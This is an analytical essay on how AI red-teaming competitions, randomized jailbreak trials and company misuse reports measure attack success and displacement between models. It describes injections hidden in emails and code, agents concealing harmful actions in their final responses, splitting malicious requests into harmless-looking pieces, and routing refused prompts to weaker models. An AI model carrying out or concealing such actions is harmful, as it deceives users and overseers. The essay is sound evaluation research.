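The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena compared 13 models from nine developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact repeats, and that 8,648 succeeded. Each attempt hid an injection in material such as an email or a code file. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 required the agent both to take a specified harmful action and to give no sign of it in its final response. Seven tested only the action, and two tested only the response.

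The attack success rate, as a share of all attempts, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attacks. Across all models, the success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission.

The security firm Gray Swan, which ran the competition, tried to keep the models' reputations from influencing the choice of target. It gave each model a random false name, different for each participant, so participants couldn't seek out Claude for the challenge or avoid it as a waste of time. It listed the models alphabetically by those names and made the first one the default, so the default was effectively random. But anyone who failed a few times could switch to another model, which participants can't do in experiments that assign defenses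 at random. The published ASRs include attempts made after such switches.

To see how well attacks worked on other models, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful ones against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR in the competition, but two other models failed more often on replay:

| Model | Share of replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B (Alibaba) | 53% |
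| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Part of the reason may be that participants spread their attempts differently across the scenarios. Gemini's attack success rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer through a graphical interface and 8.9% when it used other tools. The replay set contained at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so a popular scenario could not dominate it as it could the competition.

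Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. The 44 replayed attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL, none succeeded on Opus 4.5 and 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, highlights the same asymmetry in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

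Dziemian and colleagues conclude that strong and weak models may fail in qualitatively different ways, but the asymmetry could arise without such a difference. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that breaks the most resistant model will then break all the others, while most attacks that break the least resistant model will fail elsewhere. Real attacks are less predictable than this, and many failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken.

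The replay set contains only attacks that worked at least once, and 344 of them came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 44 from Opus 4.5. Most of the set therefore consists of attacks that had succeeded against weaker models, which helps keep Opus's replay rate low. Each model also faced the attacks that had already broken it. At least about half of Opus's 44 succeeded again, so they account for at least 22 or so of its roughly 67 failures.

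If the replay set contained only those 44 attacks, Opus 4.5 would fail at least half the time, and at least one other model would fail only 44% of the time. Opus would no longer look like the strongest model, because every attack in the set would have been selected for having beaten it.

### Could uneven effort explain the ranking?

Dziemian and colleagues argue that attack success rates (ASRs) differ because of the models themselves rather than how much attention attackers gave them. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and those with more attackers didn't tend to have higher ASRs. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate per attempt on every model, and the models' ranking was mostly stable throughout.

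This evidence is weaker than it appears. If about 145 people attacked each of 13 models, the average participant attacked only about four, so different models may have faced quite different people. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a model's ASR depends mainly on how those 50 divided their time, which can't be inferred from the number of attackers. A constant success rate suggests that the mix of attackers on a given model didn't change much, but the mix could still have differed between models.

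A single participant could noticeably affect the results. The researchers found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. They link some of the sudden rises in the number of successful attacks on a model to the discovery of reusable attacks like these.

Uneven effort could make two equally strong models appear to differ. Suppose experts succeed in 4% of attempts on either model and novices succeed in 0.5%. If experts make 14% of the attempts on one model and 23% on the other, the ASRs will be 1.0% and 1.3%. These match the actual ASRs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, respectively, so a modest difference in the share of expert attempts could account for the whole gap between them. The comparison is also weakened because Haiku ran with extended reasoning and Sonnet ran without it.

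Differences in attacker skill probably don't explain the 17-fold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the two models were equally resistant to attack, experts would have to succeed at least 17 times as often as novices. At exactly 17 times, one model would have to face only experts and the other only novices, which is very hard to believe with 12,000 attempts on Opus and 19,600 on Gemini. When the same attacks were replayed against both models, the gap was 18-fold. Selection also affects that figure, but it comes from a different procedure and supports the same conclusion.

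GPT-5.1 is difficult to rank against the other models because Gray Swan added it only for the last part of the competition. Participants attacked it in fewer scenarios, and they had already had time to practice on other models.

### The 2025 agent challenge

An earlier and larger Gray Swan competition shows more clearly how prizes can direct effort. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymized models in March and April 2025, and about 62,000 succeeded (counted as "breaks"). Participants could choose from 44 target behaviors, such as getting an agent to disclose another patient's medical records.

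Under the rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant could get credit for only one break per behavior on each model, so those who had broken the easy targets had to move to harder ones to gain more points. The top five each finished with 924 breaks, which suggests that they had run out of targets and that speed decided their order.

Stopping after a success can greatly lower a model's ASR, because most of the attempts then go to the behaviors that are hardest to elicit. Suppose a model has two target behaviors, one that succeeds in 50% of attempts and one that succeeds in 1%. Participants who try each until they succeed will need 2 attempts for the first and 100 for the second, on average. The model's ASR will be 2 in 102, or about 2%. If participants had made 100 attempts at each regardless of the results, it would have been 25.5%.

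Other prizes created different incentives. Gray Swan divided several pools of $15,000 equally among all breaks, so an easy break earned as much as a hard one. It also paid $300 to the first person to break a model on every behavior introduced in a wave of the competition, which rewarded work on models that nobody else had finished.

On balance, participants put more effort into the stronger models. Excluding two models that Gray Swan added late, the ten with the lowest ASRs received about 101,000 attempts each on average, and the ten with the highest received about 74,000. Counts of breaks can therefore be misleading. Cohere's Command R had more breaks than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3,833 against 3,380) despite its lower ASR (3.7% against 5.9%), because it received nearly twice as many attempts.

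Late arrival may have had the opposite effect on OpenAI's o3. The paper on the competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), notes that it may have inflated o3's ASR, which was 2.5% from only about 14,000 attempts. By then, participants had had weeks to develop attacks on other models and could start with the ones that worked.

The results also depended on what participants thought would satisfy the judges. Some attacks met the automated judges' criteria without achieving the intended goal, for example by tricking the agent into treating a prohibited sale as legal. Paying for successful attacks encourages participants to look for weaknesses in the judging as well as in the models.

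### Which rankings survive a change of measure

In the 2025 challenge, the ranking of models depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Participants broke every model on every behavior, so all 22 models would tie if ranked by the share of behaviors broken. When the researchers later replayed a selection of the attacks, a single try broke the models on 20% to 60% of behaviors, but ten tries raised that share to nearly 100% for most models. A model that resists single tries better than others may therefore be hardly any safer against a persistent attacker.

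The 2026 competition left more room between the models. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appears on every available measure, though its size varies a great deal:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
| Harmful actions per attempt, concealed or not | about 2% | about 16% | about 8 |
| Scenarios with at least one successful attack | 35% | 100% | 3 |
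| Success rate on replay | 2.5% | 45% | 18 |

The second row matters if an attack would harm a user even when the agent later admitted to it. Opus took harmful actions more often than its ASR indicates, but it concealed only about a quarter of them, while Gemini concealed about half of its own.

Opus 4.5 was the strongest model on all four measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest only by competition ASR, since DeepSeek V3.1 also failed in every scenario it faced, and Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did worse than Gemini on replay. The Claude and GPT models did better than most of the others both in the competition and on replay. The order of models with similar ASRs is much less certain.

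Anthropic proposed the competition, and several companies whose models were tested have employees among the paper's coauthors. But Gray Swan ran the competition, wrote the paper, and gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which can check the results.

CAISI suggests that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of different models, which seems reasonable when the differences are large. But Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates themselves as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and few real attackers would have that much information.

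Comparisons between years require the same caution. Claude models had the lowest ASRs in both Gray Swan competitions, which makes it less likely that one set of scoring rules or participants produced their lead. The lowest ASR fell from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 to 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the later competition, but this drop doesn't measure progress. The 2025 challenge included direct attacks by users, while the later one had only indirect attacks, and most of its scenarios also required the agent to conceal what it had done.

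## AI tests that assign attackers at random or fix the attacks

Some rankings from the AI attack competitions are in doubt because participants chose their own targets. A tester can remove that choice by assigning each attacker to a defense at random or by running the same attacks against every defense.

### What random assignment controls

If a coin toss decides which of two defenses an attacker faces, the attacker's skill can't affect the assignment. On average, each defense therefore gets the same share of experts, novices and unusually patient people, even if the tester never measured these traits. The attacker-mix effect, which made the stronger defense look worse in the deterrence example, is therefore zero on average.

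Random assignment can still split attackers unevenly in a small test. If 2 of 20 attackers are experts and the tester randomly splits them all into two groups of ten, there is a 47% chance that both experts end up in the same group. With 100 experts among 1,000 attackers, each group of 500 will usually get between 41 and 59 experts.

Random assignment determines who faces a defense, but attackers still decide how hard to try and when to quit. If they face several defenses in turn, they also learn as they go.

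Even with random assignment, leaving out attackers who quit can make the stronger defense look weaker. Suppose a tester assigns 100 attackers to each of two defenses. Against the weak one, 10 quit immediately and 36 of the other 90 succeed. Against the strong one, 60 quit immediately and 20 of the other 40 succeed. Attackers who kept going succeeded more often against the strong defense (50% versus 40%), but among everyone assigned, fewer succeeded against it (20% versus 36%). Random assignment protects only the comparison among everyone assigned, so the tester has to count the quitters.

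### Gandalf-RCT

The security company Lakera runs an online game called Gandalf, in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a version run as a randomized controlled trial, Gandalf-RCT. Between October 1 and November 7, 2024, Gandalf-RCT collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions, each consisting of one player's attempts at one level.

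The game assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three setups: a general chatbot, a tool that summarizes text, or a chatbot that discusses only wizards. The player then worked through six levels:

| Level | Defense |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A short instruction, such as not to reveal the password |
| C1 | B plus a filter for certain words |
| C2 | B plus a second call to the model to check for leaks |
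| C3 | A long, detailed instruction |
| D | The filter, the checker and the long instruction together |

The three C levels came in random order. In a fixed order, the last of them would always have faced the most practiced players.

The main measure is the attacker failure rate (AFR), the share of sessions in which the player never got the password. Like the team success rate, it counts each attacker once per target. Suppose ten players try a level. Three succeed on their tenth prompt, and the other seven quit after 20 prompts each. The AFR is 70%, and the ASR per attempt is 3 in 170, or 1.8%. If the seven had quit after two prompts each, the AFR would still be 70%, but the ASR would be 3 in 44, or 6.8%. But the AFR doesn't show whether a defense withstood 20 attempts by each of those players or they lost interest after two.

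Level A shows how much of the AFR can come from players leaving. It had no defense, and most players who beat it needed only one or two prompts, but its AFR was still between 10% and 17%, depending on the setup and model.

At first, the game assigned players GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 in the ratio 6:3:1. On October 23, the researchers changed this to 2:3:3 to fill gaps in the data, and also changed the shares of the setups. If equal numbers of people played before and after the change, about 71% of GPT-3.5's players would be from the earlier period, compared with 21% of GPT-4's. Any difference between early and late players would then look like a difference between models. Comparing models within each period would fix this. The order of the C levels was uniformly random throughout, so the change doesn't affect comparisons among them.

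### Selection between levels

Only players who beat level B reached the C levels, and only those who beat all three C levels reached D. Pfister and colleagues report these failure rates, shown here for four of the six levels:

| Setup and model | B | C1 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, GPT-3.5 | 21% | 52% | 82% | 81% |
| General, GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 66% | 88% | 100% |
| General, GPT-4 | 20% | 43% | 93% | 78% |
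| Summarization, GPT-3.5 | 68% | 64% | 80% | 58% |
| Summarization, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 55% | 92% | 83% |
| Summarization, GPT-4 | 53% | 57% | 99% | 75% |
| Topic, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 48% | 58% | 78% |
| Topic, GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 41% | 63% | 80% |
| Topic, GPT-4 | 52% | 44% | 91% | 88% |

In six of the nine rows, players failed less often at D than at C3, even though D includes everything in C3 and should be at least as hard to beat. This is probably because the players at D had already beaten every other level, so they were better than average and had practiced more, which makes D look weaker than it is. Tiredness would make D look stronger, because anyone who gave up there counts as a failure, but it evidently didn't outweigh the other effects in those six rows. Some of the D figures may also come from very few sessions.

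An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 players are experts and the rest are novices. Suppose also that 60% of the experts reach D and 20% of those beat it, while 5% of the novices reach D and 1% of those beat it. Then 120 experts and 40 novices play D, about 24 of them win, and the AFR is 85%. If all 1,000 had started at D with the same chances of beating it, 48 would have won and the AFR would have been 95%.

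The same thing happened between levels B and C1. C1 is B with a filter added, but players failed less often at C1 in four of the nine rows.

Players had to beat level B to reach a C level, and B was harder on some models than on others. In a footnote, Pfister and colleagues therefore limit comparisons between models to the security that a C level adds to B. In the summarization setup, for example, C1 seems about equally strong on GPT-4o-mini (55%) and GPT-4 (57%), but only 19% of players had beaten B on GPT-4o-mini, against 47% on GPT-4. If everyone who beat B went on to C1, the share who beat both was 0.19 × 0.45, or about 9%, on GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 × 0.43, or about 20%, on GPT-4, roughly twice as high.

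Within one setup and model, the C levels are easier to compare because all their players had beaten the same level B. But players had to beat their first C level to see the second, so the cleanest comparison would use only the first C level each player met. Other researchers can make that comparison with Lakera's *gandalf rct subsampled*, a public sample of the data that records each player's level order. The result would apply only to these particular defenses, since the team put more work into the long instruction than into the checker.

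The results for D also depend on who counts as having played it. Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9% of those who played D beat it in the general setup, 6.3% in summarization and 6.4% in the topic setup. But the failure rates for summarization imply that 42%, 17% and 25% of sessions at D succeeded on the three models, and any average of those rates would be well above 6.3%.

The denominator for the lower figures seems to be everyone who qualified for D, including people who never sent it a prompt. In summarization, 6.3% of all players beat the three C levels and 0.4% beat D, and 0.4 divided by 6.3 matches the lower figure of 6.3%. If that is the denominator, most people who qualified for D stopped without trying it. D looks stronger when they are counted as failures than when they are left out. The share of all players who would have beaten D if they had started there is presumably between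 the 0.4% who did beat it and the 17% to 42% of sessions that succeeded.

Starting some randomly chosen players at D would have avoided the problem. But a lot of beginners would then have faced the hardest level first, and many would probably have quit.

### Giving every attack the same number of tries

Effort is easier to control when the attacker is a program. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 published jailbreak methods by allowing each the same number of calls to the target model for every harmful request. Each response from the target counts as one call, even if it is a refusal. The attack success rate for a budget of $B$ calls is the share of the $n$ requests that succeed at least once within the budget:

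$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le b\le B} G(x_i, y_{i,b})$$

Here $y_{i,b}$ is the target's response to call $b$ for request $x_i$, and $G$ is again the judge's verdict of 1 or 0.

Three of the methods use a short list of fixed templates and run out after five or eight calls. The researchers ranked the other eight on 100 requests, averaging over five target models. Four of them show how much the budget matters:

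| Method | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (a model rewrites and disguises the request) | 40.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 97.8% (1st) | 99.4% (1st) |
| TAP (a model searches a tree of prompts) | 16.4% (2nd) | 36.4% (2nd) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 71.6% (4th) |
| Best-of-N (random variations of the request) | 9.2% (3rd) | 27.2% (4th) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 78.6% (2nd) |
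| PAIR (a model revises the prompt after each response) | 0.8% (8th) | 29.8% (3rd) | 43.0% (6th) | 54.4% (6th) |

Best-of-N would succeed more than twice as often as TAP in a study that gave Best-of-N 100 calls and TAP five, but TAP succeeds more often when each gets five calls.

He and colleagues set the budget in calls to the target model because every method needs them, and because companies limit how many a user can make and may suspend accounts that send repeated attacks. But two attacks with the same call budget can take different amounts of money and work. To succeed on 60% of requests against a small Llama model, ReNeLLM needed a budget of only one target call, but it averaged 17 calls to the model that writes its prompts. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and averaged seven calls to its prompt-writing model. The count also leaves out the price of each call and the work of designing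 templates by hand. An automated attacker's skill can also vary with the model that writes its prompts. When the researchers switched that model, the average success rate of another method, AutoDAN, rose from 28% to 49% on a second set of requests.

Equal budgets don't settle which defense is stronger either. On that second set, with up to 100 calls, two OpenAI models compare as follows:

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
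|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 97.0% | 98.5% |

GPT-4o looks safer than gpt-oss-120b against Best-of-N but much less safe against TAP. If each method is treated as a type of attacker, neither model is stronger by the definition used so far. A standardized rate over Best-of-N and TAP would favor gpt-oss-120b unless Best-of-N made up more than about 79% of the mix. But an attacker free to choose would use ReNeLLM, against which the two models hardly differ.

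*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports the same kind of disagreement on newer models, using one set of requests and one judge. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, with a mean of 29.5%. Attacks that repeatedly sample new prompts succeeded 50.9% of the time on GPT-5.1, compared with 26.8% for attacks that use the target's responses. On GPT-4, the order was reversed, with 45.0% for the sampling attacks and 71.5% for those that use responses. The 29.5% mean is a standardized rate whose mix depends on which attacks the researchers included.

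### What fixed attacks leave out

Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate its robustness because the attacks aren't adapted to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

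That is strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's original test where they could and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it, and they warn that the resulting rates may not be comparable. They also object to limiting how much computation the attacker can use, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. A company that can cut off an account after 20 attempts also has reason to care how many attempts an attack needs.

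He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They compared the most successful attack of each kind against each defense. On one model, the average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, which cost more, on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so some of the gap may come from the choice of cases rather than from adaptation.

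An adaptive attack can also be too weak to be informative. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, tested it with a program that was supposed to learn from the target's responses but never got a useful signal. The paper declines to count the program's failure as evidence of robustness, which seems right. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defense, the new attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed one because they had to differ from every attack the benchmark started with. Real attackers have no such rule and would keep using whatever works.

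Attacks that people adapted to one defense aren't adaptive when replayed against another. *CounterSteer* (2026) makes this point about its own replay of the LLMail-Inject attacks. The replayed attacks rarely worked even without the new defense, partly because the scenario included its own protective instructions. Removing those instructions raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%. The replay results of both Abdelnabi et al. and Dziemian et al. depended on which attacks they replayed.

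Pfister and colleagues examined successful Gandalf-RCT sessions whose final prompt had escaped every defense. They calculated that, with the combined defenses, ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of them. But the players weren't playing under that rule. If they had been, some would presumably have been more careful with their early prompts or started a new session, so 75% is probably too high.

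A partial remedy is to collect attacks from several sources and count a target as broken if any of them works. *Render Before Reading* (2026) did this for a simulated banking assistant, pooling attacks from human experts and two automated methods and replaying them against six models. Every model faced the same 45 combinations of user task and attacker goal. The pooled result represents an attacker who picks the best available method better than an average over methods does. But a model that contributed many of the attacks may look worse for that reason, as with the replay set from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

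Fixed attacks make defenses comparable but don't adapt to them, while free attackers adapt but also choose where to spend their effort. A test could keep most of both advantages by randomly assigning each skilled attacker to one defense, with no earlier levels to pass, giving everyone the same number of tries and counting those who quit. This would be expensive, since the seven experts who wrote attacks for *Render Before Reading* cost about $20,000 for 144 hours of work in total. It would also measure only how well a defense holds up against people who have agreed to attack it, not how many others it would have deterred or sent elsewhere.

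## Incident and misuse records from AI in use

Records of AI in everyday use can show some things that tests with recruited attackers can't, such as which systems people choose to misuse. Most of these records come from two public databases, which gather reports from outside sources, and from AI companies that describe misuse of their own products.

### Where the records come from

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, backed by more than 3,000 outside reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). People are invited to submit a case even when they doubt that it qualifies, and the editors accept or reject it under a growing set of rules. The editors give each event one entry, however many articles cover it, and can group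 very similar events as variants of one incident, so a large number of near-identical failures may add little to the total.

The AI Incident Database cites aviation as a model because deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. That rate accounts for changes in how much people fly. If people now flew ten times as far as in 1970, total deaths would have fallen only about eightfold. AI has no agreed equivalent of the passenger mile, so a rise in incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous or just that people use it more.

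The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in the news. Its monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so it misses events that don't make the news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while the problem grows. For example, if stories about AI cyberattacks rise from 100 to 150 while all stories about AI incidents rise from 1,000 to 3,000, the share for cyberattacks drops from 10% to 5%.

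AI companies can find misuse that never reaches the news because they can often see what users ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel" activity it had found and warns that the cases aren't typical. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, its leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. For a separate analysis, Anthropic used a larger set of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but neither collection includes the people it didn't catch.

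OpenAI also publishes selected cases, and the subject changes from one edition to the next. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) dealt mainly with scams and covert influence operations. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which had spread claims that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. An October report covered Russian and Iranian propaganda, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Counting the cases in each edition would mostly measure what OpenAI had decided to write about.

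The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined activity on Google's Gemini models, the group's own research, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The November edition covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. Mandiant's investigations start with organizations that ask for help, while Gemini's records cover people who chose Gemini, so no single number of attempts could serve as the denominator for both.

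### From an attempt to a public count

One of Anthropic's cases shows how much has to happen before misuse is counted. In May 2026, a classifier that screens for biological dangers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how easily it spreads and evades the immune system.

People choose a model before they misuse it. These virologists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and they used a platform that disguised where its traffic came from. Stronger safeguards may send such people to other models, which lowers the count. But a more capable model is also a more attractive target, and Anthropic has given its more capable models stronger safeguards, so both effects can occur at once. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with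 the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

A defense can also change how many attempts each person makes. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building spying software. The safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the work into small pieces that looked harmless. Splitting a project this way would increase the total number of requests in a log but might reduce the number that look suspicious.

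Failed attempts can enter the record too. Anthropic published the chikungunya case even though it found evidence that its classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original requests. The block prompted the investigation. If the classifier had been weaker, Claude might have helped with the application without anyone at Anthropic noticing.

The expected number of published cases is

$$R = M \times d \times p$$

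where $M$ is the number of cases of misuse or attempted misuse, $d$ is the share that the company detects, and $p$ is the share of detected cases that it publishes. Suppose a company publishes one detected case in 20. A new filter halves the number of cases from 1,000 to 500 and raises the detection rate from 10% to 40%. Published cases then double, from 5 to 10. Now suppose the filter instead drives people to hide behind stolen accounts, so that detection falls to 2%. Published cases then drop by 90%, from 5 to an average of 0.5, although misuse has again only halved.

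A French-speaking hacktivist rotated through stolen access keys so that the traffic would blend in with that of the keys' owners. Others open new accounts when companies close their old ones. The chikungunya platform's operator was back within days of a ban, and one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Faster bans could therefore raise the number of banned accounts even if the number of people behind them stayed the same. For the same reason, the 832 accounts in Anthropic's other dataset may represent far fewer than 832 attackers.

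The company then decides whether and when to publish. Anthropic's September report includes operations it disrupted as early as December, so a count by publication date would show a surge in September. A company may also be more willing to publish attacks that its safeguards stopped, because stopping them reflects well on it. In that case, a stronger defense would again raise the public count.

Finally, someone has to record the case, and more than one organization may record the same operation. Anthropic describes how Russian spies took over hotel WiFi systems to infect guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft reported the same method in July. Adding the two companies' cases together could therefore count one operation twice. The AI Incident Database would normally treat the second report as more evidence of the first event, if its editors recognized that both described the same event.

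### Do attackers switch models?

Anthropic's report contains the most detailed public evidence of attackers using several models. Six of its cases bear on displacement:

| Case | What Anthropic reports | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Gave up on Claude Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model | Strong |
| Chikungunya platform | Sent prompts that Claude would refuse to more permissive models | Strong |
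| Bird flu researcher | Used only two of Anthropic's weakest models | Suggestive |
| Dating-app network | Used Claude for conversations and other models for images and short replies | None |
| Chinese air-defense targeting software | Ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude | None |
| Malian surveillance platform | Used Claude to design software that ran on local models | None |

Zhipu was trying to distill Claude, which means training its own model on Claude's answers. It especially wanted Fable's hacking skills, but Fable's safeguards made the attack less effective. Anthropic observed Zhipu employees switching to Opus 4.6 and another company's model, and reports that they did so "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The report doesn't give evidence for that motive. Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other company's model's answers, so most of the extraction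 that Fable's safeguards displaced seems to have moved to that competitor.

The motive is clearer in the chikungunya case because of a test that the platform's developer ran before releasing a new version. The test used prompts that Claude normally rejects, and it failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

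Rerouting of this kind can make the stronger model's record look better while harm increases. Suppose a platform receives 100 dangerous prompts a day, of which Claude blocks 95 and answers 5. The developer then sends all 100 to a model that answers 60. Claude's daily counts of blocked and successful attempts both fall to zero, while the total number of harmful answers rises from 5 to 60. If Anthropic didn't know about the other model, it could wrongly conclude that attackers had been deterred.

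The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic infers that its classifiers had forced the researcher onto these weaker models, but doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger one. Price or habit could also explain the choice. If Anthropic is right, the displacement did some good, because it estimates that the weaker models gave only limited, mostly clerical help. Displacement can also increase harm, as it may have done when airport metal detectors pushed some hijackers toward kidnapping.

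The other three cases show attackers combining models. The dating-app network gave each model a separate job, and nothing suggests it did so because a model had refused. The Malian and Chinese developers may have wanted local models for secrecy or reliability. Whatever their reasons, misuse of a model on someone's own computers appears in no AI company's logs, so statistics drawn from those logs miss it. The finished surveillance platform kept running after Anthropic banned the Malian developer.

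OpenAI's evidence also mostly concerns actors who combine models, and its wording is more cautious. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reported that some actors, apparently from China, seemed to have used or tried to use OpenAI's models and those of another US company. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described the use of several models as a growing trend. In one example, an influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added that one operation may use different models at different stages. Someone who uses one model for text and another for video may not have been refused by either.

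Companies can sometimes track a person across services by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. But Anthropic doesn't report which service the person used first, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI's bans caused the move.

Displacement between AI models therefore happens, at least among determined and well-resourced users. The evidence doesn't show how common it is, because people who gave up after a refusal don't appear in these case studies. The best examples also come from a company with an interest in showing that its safeguards drive attackers away.

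Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or the restricted Mythos models. Strong safeguards may be part of the reason, but so may limited availability. The public has no access to the Mythos models, and Anthropic launched Fable only on June 9, 2026, so it was available for less than a third of the period covered.

### What misuse records show well

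Misuse records can reveal harm that a test of individual prompts would miss. In two weeks of April 2026, the dating-app network ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary roleplay app, and no single conversation showed that customers were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. Investigators could see the fraud only by looking at the whole business.

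The records also include a case of an attacker searching for methods that work. An AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to make it reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger attack. If 12 techniques had worked, the trial's success rate would have been about 0.1%, but the larger attack would have used only those 12, so the low rate would have badly understated the danger.

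Some cases include a count of all attempts, including the failures that news reports tend to leave out. The French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organizations and got inside at least 14, or at least a third. That figure describes the organizations' security rather than Claude's safeguards, and it comes from one attacker who chose the targets.

Case studies can also correct an exaggerated picture of the threat. Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its report on a six-point scale of reach. Four scored 1 or 2, meaning they hardly spread beyond their own accounts. Three scored 3, and one, which broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic, scored 4. A tally that gave each operation equal weight would hide these differences in reach.

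A systematic search of the logs can give a better picture of typical use than a collection of striking cases. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone who read only its five published biology cases might have guessed that most such research was dangerous. But the search covered only users Anthropic could link to those institutions.

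Records of real use also show what attackers want when nobody has assigned them a target. Zhipu wanted hacking skills, the virologists wanted help with grant applications, and several propagandists wanted large volumes of text that didn't sound machine-written. A red team could use these cases to choose realistic goals, but not to estimate how often each goal occurs.

### Misbehavior by AI agents

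AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, can cause incidents without any attacker. Attackers don't distort the records of these incidents by choosing the most vulnerable system, but the company's decisions about which tasks to give its agents, which logs to search and which cases to publish still do.

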